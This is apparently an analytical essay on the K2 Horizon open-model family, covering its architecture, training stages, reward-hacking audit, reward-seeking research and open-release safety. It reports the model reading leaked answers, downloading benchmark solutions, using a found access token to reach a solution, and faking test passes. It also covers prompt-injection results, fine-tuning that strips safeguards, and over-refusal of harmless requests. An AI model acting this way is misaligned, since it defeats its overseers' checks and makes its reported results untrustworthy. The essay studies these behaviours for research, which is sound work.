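The architecture is the biggest problem for anyone who wants to know what MoVA contributes. The 36B-A4B differs from the 32B in its experts, value matrices, gate, depth and width all at once. Separate experiments could isolate each cause:

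| Possible cause | Experiment |
| --- | --- |
| Learning rate | Train a sparse and a dense model at several rates each, and compare them at their best rates |
| Data order | Train the same model once in order A and once in order B |
| Experts | Train two models that differ only in whether they use experts or one dense network per layer, with equal active parameters |
| MoVA | Replace the 64 value matrices with one, and use 128 ordinary experts per layer instead of 100, nine of them active instead of eight |
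| Softplus gate | Train the same model with a sigmoid gate and with no gate |
| Depth and width | Train dense models of equal size with different shapes |

In the MoVA experiment, the model without MoVA has 28 extra experts, which hold as many parameters as the 63 value matrices it lacks. The two models therefore have the same total number of parameters, and their active parameter counts differ by only about 2 percent. Without the extra experts, the MoVA model might perform better simply because it was bigger.

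Researchers could start with small models. Training a model with 0.5 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens would cost about 630 dollars, using the same simple formula and prices as for a full rerun. A gain at that size might not carry over to 36 billion parameters, but a clear failure would be a reason for caution about a larger run.

The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models offer a better-controlled comparison than the one the K2 Team emphasizes, because they share their batches, data order, learning rate, weight decay, width and number of attention heads. The sparse 36B-A4B uses 24 percent more active parameters and scores between 2.6 and 8.0 points higher on the eight tests above. That gain must come from the experts, MoVA, the gate or the 12 extra layers, or from chance differences between single runs.

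### Two studies for the identical-batch pairs

The first study would identify which documents each model memorizes. Researchers could take distinctive passages from the public web data, give a model the first 50 tokens of each, and check whether it continues with the exact next 50. In such studies, it is usually hard to separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of how often and how recently it trained on a passage. Within each pair, both models trained on every passage equally often and at the same steps, though outsiders don't know which steps those were.

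Running this test on the 7B and 32B would show whether the large model memorizes everything the small one does and more, or a partly different set. Comparing the 3.7B with the sparse 36B-A4B would help show whether memorization depends on the parameters a model stores or on those it uses for each token. Active parameters probably matter most if the sparse model memorizes little more than the 3.7B, and stored parameters if it memorizes far more. The answer would matter to authors whose work is in the training data and to developers choosing between dense and sparse designs.

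The second study would test which kinds of text the extra stored parameters help with. Researchers could write new passages about long-established facts, and new logic puzzles that contain all the information needed to solve them. They would measure the loss of the 3.7B and 36B-A4B on each token, using checkpoints from the same training step where both are available. If the extra parameters mainly store facts, the sparse model's advantage should be largest on names, dates and numbers that can't be inferred from the preceding text, and small on the puzzles.

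One existing result fits that idea. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the fine-tuned 36B-A4B answers 18.8 percent of questions correctly and the 32B answers 18.2 percent. The two models have about the same total number of parameters, but the 32B uses seven times as many per token.

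## How behaviour changes between training stages

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 375B flagship passed 37.8 percent of its attempts at the end of mid-training and 70.2 percent on release. The K2 Team tested checkpoints in between to find out which behaviours changed at each stage.

IFM ran Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, using Terminus-2, a program that connects the model to the computer and keeps one terminal session open for the whole attempt. A command can therefore hang or print nothing for minutes, and the model has to decide what to do next. IFM used no Terminal-Bench tasks in RL.

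| | End of mid-training | After RL and merging | Released model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts passed | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
| Attempts with an interrupt loop | 12.9% | 11.6% | Under 1% |
| Waits among repeated commands | Under 5% | About half | Nearly all |
| Replies rejected for their format, per attempt | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |

An interrupt loop is a run of five or more turns in which the model keeps trying to interrupt, exit or kill something. RL barely changed how often these loops occurred, but it made exact repeats within them rare. Before RL, 61.8 percent of consecutive turns inside loops repeated exactly the same commands, and in 57 attempts the model also repeated whole blocks of reasoning word for word, up to 76 times in a row. After RL and merging, 0.3 percent of turns inside loops were exact repeats. The loops themselves almost disappeared in the first phase of SFT.

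The pattern is similar on AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model declines to answer a factual question it would otherwise get wrong. The flagship scored 15.1 on this measure at the end of mid-training, 34.9 after merging and 74.7 on release, while the share of questions it answered correctly stayed between 23 and 25 percent. IFM had trained one of the five RL versions to abstain, but most of the change came later, during SFT.

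SFT also accounts for about three quarters of the gain on Terminal-Bench. The disappearance of loops can explain less than half of SFT's contribution. The merged model's attempts contained a loop 11.6 percent of the time, so even if all of those failures had become passes, the score would have risen by 11.6 points. It rose by 24.1.

Some of the rest probably came from learning the reply format. Terminus-2 rejects replies it can't parse, and the merged model lost more than three turns per attempt this way. The merged model's score of 46.1 may understate its ability, and some of the gain from SFT may not carry over to other software. An outsider could check this by running both checkpoints with a version of Terminus-2 that accepts loosely formatted replies.

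### Where the waiting came from

When the terminal stalls, the released model usually waits. The K2 Team attributes this to the training data. In the Terminus-2 demonstrations that IFM used for SFT, the teacher model waited in 70.1 percent of the turns that followed unchanged output. The terminal-style data for the last mid-training stage contained 446 such turns, and none was a wait.

According to the K2 Team, waiting emerged during RL, before the model had trained on any Terminus-2 demonstrations. The demonstrations can explain why waiting later became nearly universal, but not its earlier rise from under 5 percent of repeated commands to about half.

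RL can spread a habit that nobody rewards directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the effect follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if an attempt shows a trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is equals

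$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Suppose 10 percent of attempts include waiting, and an update makes each of those attempts 1.5 times as likely. The average of $\omega s$ is then 0.15. Since $\omega$ always averages 1, the covariance is $0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$, and waiting rises to 15 percent of attempts. This can happen even if the update doesn't reward waiting itself, as long as attempts that include waiting succeed more often. If no attempts include waiting, the covariance is zero and the behaviour can't start.

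Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The equation closely predicted how much the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed over 100 updates.

Waiting in K2 Horizon could have spread in the same way, since the model already waited occasionally before RL. IFM's figures for the knowledge-work version, one of five RL versions, also suggest that RL mostly made existing abilities more reliable. That version's success rate on a single attempt rose from 73.3 to 89.3 percent, while the share of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 90.7 to 98.1 percent.

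Merging is another possible cause. The merged model scored 68.1 on the web-search test BrowseComp, compared with 62.5 for the version IFM trained specifically for search, so merging can change behaviour by itself. The K2 Team gives no Terminal-Bench scores for the five versions before merging, so it is unclear whether any of them already waited.

The demonstrations also changed many things at once. They came from different teacher models, used a new reply format and covered several kinds of work. An experiment could separate the waiting from everything else:

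1. Have an open-weight teacher solve a few thousand terminal tasks in Terminus-2, since IFM did not publish its own demonstrations.
2. Fine-tune two copies of the same K2 Horizon checkpoint on them. For the second copy, leave the waiting turns in the text but don't count them in the loss, so that the model doesn't learn to produce them.
3. Show both copies the same set of stalled terminal sessions and measure how often each one waits.

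If only the first copy waits more than before, the demonstrations of waiting caused the change. If both copies do, something else in the data caused it.

### The /workspace habit

The link between data and behaviour is much clearer in a case where IFM made a mistake. For mid-training, it had a Qwen model solve coding tasks based on real GitHub changes, which produced 2.3 million trajectories. IFM varied the tasks' style, difficulty, number of hints and other features, but in every trajectory the code was in a folder called `/workspace`.

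The model learned to look for code in `/workspace`, and kept doing so when IFM tested it on code stored elsewhere. Tasks that didn't mention the right folder took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40 percent. From the fourth mid-training stage on, IFM used trajectories with varied folder names and added a turn in which the agent checks which folder it is in.

This is better evidence than the waiting study because few kinds of training could teach a model to look for one particular folder, whereas many could teach it to be patient. The K2 Team doesn't say how well the fix worked. Outsiders could find out by running the same tasks on checkpoints from just before and just after the fourth stage, with the code in `/workspace` for half of the attempts and somewhere else for the other half. If the fix worked, the results for the two halves would differ less at the later checkpoint.

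The case also shows that checking the quality of examples one at a time can miss a fault. Each trajectory was fine by itself, and only someone comparing many of them would notice that the folder was always the same.

### Tracing outputs to training text

IFM found the cause of the `/workspace` habit because its engineers knew how they had built the data. Researchers without that knowledge have three main ways to trace an output to the training text that led to it.

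The simplest way to trace a model's answer to its training data is to search for matching passages. Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds long word-for-word matches between an answer and the model's full training data within seconds. This works well for quotations and memorised facts. However, a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, and the search misses habits such as waiting, which have no fixed wording.

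Gradient methods estimate the effect of a document directly. TracIn, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, uses checkpoints saved during training. For a training document $z$ and an output $q$, it calculates

$$\text{influence}(z,q) = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla L(w_k; z)\cdot\nabla L(w_k; q),$$

where $w_k$ are the weights at checkpoint $k$, $\eta_k$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss. The product is positive if a training step on the document would also have made the output more likely. K2 Horizon's checkpoints suit this method, but the formula assumes plain gradient descent. Without the optimizer states that AdamW uses to rescale each gradient, the estimates would be rougher.

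The most reliable method is to retrain with the suspected text removed or changed. It also takes the most compute, although a short stretch of training is often enough.

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used Ai2's Olmo 3, whose post-training data is public too, to study how often a model writes that it is probably being tested. They note that the rate roughly doubled between two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that had the same base model and post-training data and differed only by about three more weeks of RL. This comparison is far better controlled than one between K2 Horizon's stages, where data and training method change together.

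For cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, outsiders repeated the first 100 steps of the model's SFT, using Ai2's data in its original order, and saved the weights every 25 steps. This let them examine the model between Ai2's published checkpoints. Nobody outside IFM can do the same for K2 Horizon's SFT, because IFM has released only the pipelines for that stage.

For the `/workspace` habit, though, a pipeline may be as useful as the data. A folder name that never changes is usually written into the code, so an outsider could find it there unless IFM published only the corrected version. The 70.1 percent figure for waiting, however, depends on what the teachers happened to do, so nobody can recalculate it without the demonstrations.

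### Passing tests without solving the task

A higher pass rate doesn't always mean that a model solves more tasks as intended. IFM audited the released flagship's 712 attempts at Terminal-Bench, eight for each task. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, read the full record of each of the 500 passes, along with the task, the reference solution and the test results. It flagged 24 passes as reward hacking:

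- In eight, the model read the expected answer in files that had set up the task.
- In five, it copied a fix from the public repository of the software it was supposed to repair.
- In five, it used correct results that were visible elsewhere in the files provided.
- In four, it downloaded the benchmark's own solution.
- In two, it made the tests pass without doing the work.

Counting all 24 as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2 to 66.9 percent. The corrected rate depends somewhat on what counts as cheating. Five of the 24 were copied fixes, all from a single task, and people don't usually accuse a programmer of cheating for looking up an existing fix. If those five count as passes, the corrected rate is 67.6 percent.

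In one attempt, the model accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover. It then found an access token on the machine, used it to locate the task in the benchmark's public repository, and wrote "Jackpot!" when it saw the solution. The word appears in four of the 500 passes, and the judge flagged all four.

Cases like these are easy to catch because the model's written reasoning reveals them. The K2 Team reports no human check of the verdicts, so it is unknown how many less obvious cases the judge missed or how many of the 24 it got wrong. Every seven missed cases would lower the pass rate by about another percentage point. IFM audited only passes, so the count leaves out attempts in which the model tried to cheat and failed.

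The audit also makes it harder to compare K2 Horizon with other models. The K2 Team lists MiniMax M3 at 65.2 percent and GLM-5.2 at 77.9, but didn't correct those scores in the same way. Correcting only K2 Horizon's score shrinks its lead over MiniMax M3 from five points to less than two. A fair ranking would need the same audit for every model.

### Finding out when reward hacking begins

IFM audited only the released model, so its results don't show at which stage the model learned the behaviour. Running the audit on earlier checkpoints could narrow down the stage, and therefore the explanation.

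If the model already hacks at the end of mid-training, the likely sources are the pre-training text and the early agent trajectories. If the behaviour first becomes common after RL, faulty graders are the most likely cause. The agent that built IFM's coding environments often wrote graders that approved anything, and on some science tasks the model being trained could have changed its own grade. IFM added checks against both problems, but RL would have reinforced any loophole the checks missed.

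A jump in a behaviour during SFT would suggest that the model learned it from the teachers' demonstrations. For the last phase of SFT, IFM kept only demonstrations that had ended correctly, but this filter would not by itself have removed one in which the teacher found a leaked answer.

Counting flagged passes at each checkpoint would be misleading, since a weaker model may fail to hack only because it can't find the leaked answer. The judge flagged 24 of the released model's 80 attempts (30 percent) at the ten tasks where it found cases. A better test would give every checkpoint those ten tasks, audit the failures as well as the passes, and add a version in which the leaked answer is in plain view. Researchers should hide from the judge which checkpoint made each attempt, and check a sample of its verdicts themselves. The cost would be modest compared with training, but running the flagship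 still requires a large server.

### Whether RL teaches a model to seek reward

Reward hacking is a behaviour, and researchers have recently tried to measure the motive behind it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that. A model that avoids tampering with the tests only because a grader might notice is seeking reward, even though it isn't hacking. A simple game-playing program can also hack its reward by exploiting a flaw in its scoring, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a reward.

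IFM's "Jackpot!" example may contain both. After finding the solution, the model decided to carry out the recovery properly, and one reason it gave was that the result would be "robust against any verifier variant". The K2 Team chose this single example, so it is weak evidence of how often the model reasons this way.

Behaviour alone usually can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model aiming for a high score and a model aiming to do the task well act alike whenever the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what its grader rewards. According to OpenAI, which took part in the work, the documents imitated academic papers, news articles and textbooks. If the copies then behave differently, the model's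 beliefs about the grader are affecting what it does.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included RL but no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader said to reward finishing the task | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
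| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend on average across 14 coding tests, where the documents described preferences about programming style. When the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other, the gap changed little. This control makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorb any new document more readily.

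At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises than before, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies' rates of broken promises is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

*Physics of RL* concludes from a simple mathematical model that more varied RL may make reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a trick specific to one environment doesn't help in the next. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework that breaks down the change in a trait during RL into the training pressures that cause it. They aim to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

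*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, and o3 may have had far more RL than Olmo 3. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that K2 Horizon became a reward-seeker just because IFM used RL.

K2 Horizon would be a useful third case, because IFM did SFT after RL. The final demonstrations could have weakened a tendency that RL had created, or added one from the teachers. Outsiders could reuse the original document sets, which *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* links to on Hugging Face, but they would need to replace references to OpenAI with references to IFM.

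### Which checkpoints are available

All of these studies depend on checkpoints from RL and SFT. The K2 Team writes that its published checkpoints come "from every training stage", but its totals don't separate RL from SFT or show whether the five RL versions from before the merge are available. Before planning such a study, a researcher would need to check Hugging Face for checkpoints labelled as SFT, RL or pre-merge RL.

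The other models offer comparisons that need only a few checkpoints, because IFM trained them differently after mid-training:

| Model | RL | Training after RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 375B-A23B | Five versions, merged | SFT on 330 billion tokens |
| 36B-A4B and 32B | None | SFT on 270 billion tokens |
| 7B and 3.7B | Several versions, merged | SFT on 250 billion tokens, then training against loops |
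| 0.9B | Mathematics and coding in turn, then two further versions, merged | Learning from several RL-trained teachers, no SFT |

The 32B model reached 62.6 percent on Terminal-Bench without any RL, so RL is not necessary for a good score. If it also waits when the terminal stalls, demonstrations are enough to teach that habit. The 0.9B model had RL but no SFT, so it could test whether RL can teach the habit without demonstrations. It is probably too weak to finish many of the tasks, but researchers could show every model the same recorded sessions, each stopped when the terminal stalls, and compare the next command.

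## Whether publishing every stage is safe

IFM can't take K2 Horizon back, because anyone who has downloaded the weights, data or checkpoints can keep and copy them. The usual argument for releasing everything anyway is that outsiders can inspect what a developer publishes, that they find faults when they do, and that the benefit exceeds the added risk.

Eric Xing's case for openness as good science relies mainly on the first two. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give a more conditional defence. They argue that the benefits of openness are substantial and grow with how much a developer shares, but don't settle whether to release any particular frontier model. They have a stake in the question, since the framework is joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models.

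### What outsiders can inspect and what they find

Some safety research is possible with weights alone. For example, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares what happens inside a model when it refuses a request because it lacks the knowledge to answer and when it refuses because the request is harmful. The method requires direct access to the model's internal calculations.

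Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 podcast interview that open weights differ from open-source software because people can't see inside a model as they can read a program. This is a good objection to releasing only weights, but a weaker one to releasing training text and code, which people can read. It still applies to K2 Horizon's later stages, for which IFM published pipelines but not the data they produced.

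The best evidence that inspection finds serious faults comes from LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it contained links to child sexual abuse images, which outsiders could not have discovered in a private dataset. LAION withdrew the dataset and later published a cleaned version.

Outsiders have found much less in K2 Horizon so far. Cornelißen noticed the broken dataset links, but IFM itself reported most of the known faults, including a security lapse. The K2 Team writes that an access token it had placed in the RL sandboxes also gave access to IFM's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their tasks. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from the published files.

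The more serious objection is that finding a fault doesn't remove it. A company that hosts a model can correct it for every user at once, but Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open model works only where downstream developers adopt it. People who had already downloaded LAION-5B could likewise keep the old version.

### Risks of open weights in general

Most of the risk comes from the weights. Once a model is public, its developer can't see who misuses it or cut them off. Tse and colleagues add that users can remove safety features and any built-in labelling of AI-generated text, and that even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

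Removing safeguards takes little work. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods. Running and fine-tuning the 375B flagship takes expensive hardware, which limits its misuse to well-resourced groups. The 7B doesn't need such hardware, but it is also less capable.

### What checkpoints, data and pipelines add

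Early checkpoints may lack safety training that came later. This difference between early and late checkpoints is less sharp in K2 Horizon than in most models, because IFM included safety conversations in the pool it turned into pre-training text. For the later stages, IFM processed two public safety datasets from NVIDIA with 175,491 examples, about 1 percent of the examples it took from public sources. None of the flagship's five RL versions was trained specifically for safety.

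A mid-training checkpoint might therefore help with a request that the released model refuses. It would also be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary base model, since by then the flagship already succeeded in over a third of its attempts at Terminal-Bench. But anyone able to run that checkpoint could probably fine-tune the refusals out of the final model, so the checkpoint saves an attacker only a modest amount of work. Accidents are more likely, because a company that loads the wrong version, or chooses an early one for its test scores, would be deploying a model for which IFM has reported no safety tests.

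Publishing early checkpoints is much riskier when a developer removes dangerous knowledge late in training, a technique called unlearning, because an attacker could download an earlier checkpoint that still contains the knowledge. A developer who intends to publish every stage therefore has to keep the knowledge out of the model from the beginning.

Publishing the data has different risks. It redistributes any private or abusive material that the filters missed, and it can reveal what a developer removed. Someone could compare TxT360-v2 with the Common Crawl archive and list the missing pages. If a developer had filtered out weapons-related text, that text would be on the list, but mixed in with a vast number of duplicates and low-quality pages.

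The pipelines could also help people train models for harmful work. IFM's annotation tool labels code changes by technical area, including security, and another tool turns code changes into tasks for coding agents. Someone could use the two together to train an agent to be better at hacking or at fixing vulnerabilities.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning a dangerous subject. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, such as "pathogen". In some versions, a small classifier then screened the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version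 dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4 percent of the pre-training documents.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons, and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

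This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which costs roughly 100 dollars at three dollars per GPU-hour. A determined group could spend far more. The filtered models could also use the dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, and no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. That weakness matters for K2 Horizon because IFM trained it to search the web and read long documents. However, a person who can find the right documents for the model can also read them without it.

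Later research suggests that filtering scales well. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger language models, up to 5 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by alternating normal training with steps that raised the model's loss on unwanted text, using medical papers as the test case. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

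Filtering training data works less well for narrow topics and for habits such as refusing harmful requests, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The review also leaves open whether filtering can limit a model's hacking ability, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This is a serious gap for a family of coding agents like K2 Horizon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that filtering very large datasets is expensive and error-prone and can lower their quality.

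### Whether IFM filtered its data

None of the filters the K2 Team describes is meant to remove dangerous knowledge. IFM may still have done such filtering, because it carried over some processing steps from K2-V2 and documented them in that model's report. The corpus includes papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, and a keyword list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would probably flag many of them.

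The synthetic text may contain less information about dangerous biology than the web pages do. GPT-OSS produced most of that text, and OpenAI wrote in its model card that it had filtered material on biological and other weapons from the model's training data. But IFM also gave GPT-OSS web documents to draw on, so some of their content could have passed into the synthetic text.

Compute was not a strong reason to skip filtering. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 2,900 GPU-hours to filter 550 billion tokens. At that rate, IFM's 22 trillion tokens would take about 115,000 GPU-hours, less than 3 percent of the estimated time for pre-training the four models that share the corpus. Outsiders can still find out how much text the filter would flag, because the *Deep Ignorance* filtering code and about half of IFM's training mix are public.

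### IFM's safety tests

IFM tested the six finished models in two settings, as chatbots and as agents with tools. The chat test had 88 tasks in English with up to 200 prompts each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. On general harmful requests, the flagship scored 0.976 out of 1 and the 0.9B model scored 0.873, so even the smallest model refuses most openly harmful requests.

The flagship's overall score of 0.901 is the same as K2-V2's, but the two models fail in different ways. K2 Horizon is more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals (0.918 against 0.967), and does worse on cybersecurity and privacy (0.828 against 0.911). It scored only 0.760 on requests for help with cyberattacks. K2-V2 refuses harmless requests more often, though K2 Horizon also wrongly declined about half of the prompts in two difficult sets of harmless questions.

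IFM also tested whether the flagship would refuse abusive requests about institutions in the United Arab Emirates, including government bodies and the royal family, and it scored 0.995. Outsiders would need to read the prompts to judge whether IFM had correctly separated abuse from legitimate criticism.

The results for agents are much worse. IFM gave four models 254 harmful tasks and 57 harmless ones in isolated test environments, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded most of the results. Forty of the harmful tasks tested prompt injection, an attack in which the user's request is innocent but a web page, file or tool output contains hidden instructions to do harm.

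| | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct harmful requests fully refused | 58.2% | 71.6% | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Prompt injections fully refused | 2.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| All harmful tasks ending without usable help | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

K2 Horizon fully refused only one of the 40 prompt injections, and 55 percent led it to cause substantial or complete harm. It also refused 30 percent of direct requests for harmful file operations, compared with 85 percent for GLM-5.2. The K2 Team concludes that the model detects risk mainly from a request's wording and often misses it in the actions themselves. Size makes little difference, since the 32B model gave no usable help on about as many harmful tasks as the flagship did.

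IFM advises users to have a person approve important actions and to restrict access to files and code execution. It says the results don't support unattended use at any model size. The Apache licence doesn't require anyone to follow this advice.

These were IFM's own tests, and they probably make the models look safer than they are. The chat prompts were fixed, so no attacker could try again after seeing a refusal. IFM also excluded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from both tests.

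A more basic limitation of refusal rates is that they describe the model as IFM published it, and an attacker can change an open model. Safety then depends on how much help the model could give with its safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of open models set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "uplift studies", which measure how much a model improves a would-be attacker's abilities, but the K2 Team reports none.

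### Finding out when refusal appears

IFM reports no safety tests of the intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders could run such tests, since most of the chat prompts come from published benchmarks. The results would show when the models learned to refuse and when they began to refuse too much.

Testing only the finished model can miss problems that appear earlier in training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a model during safety training and found that its probability of refusing ordinary requests reached about 10 percent in the early and middle phases.

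*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals for safety share an internal signal and separate clearly only in a model's last layers. Training a model to admit ignorance might therefore also make it decline harmless requests. K2 Horizon is well suited to testing this because the flagship learned to say "I don't know" mostly during SFT.

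A researcher could give the same harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, such as how to kill a stuck computer process, to checkpoints from before and after SFT. A rise in both kinds of refusal at the same stage would support the idea. If the model already refused these prompts at the end of pre-training, the safety conversations in the pre-training text would be a more likely cause.

### Whether the benefit exceeds the added risk

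The strongest argument that K2 Horizon adds little risk is that better models were already available to download. GLM-5.2 beats the flagship on 14 of the 17 scores the K2 Team reports for both models. An attacker who wanted a capable open model would have had little reason to wait for IFM's.

The weakness of this argument is that almost any developer can use it. As long as someone else's open model is slightly better, each new release looks harmless by comparison, even while open models as a whole become more dangerous. Some defenders of openness have accepted that it must have a limit. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta did much to popularise open weights, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced as AI approached superintelligence.

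IFM has not shown that K2 Horizon is below such a limit, because it didn't measure the most dangerous capabilities. The comparison with GLM-5.2 makes a large added risk unlikely, but it doesn't replace that measurement. The case for also publishing the data and checkpoints is stronger. Once the weights were public, withholding the rest would have prevented little misuse and would have stopped outsiders from checking the training text for dangerous material or finding out when the models learned to refuse.
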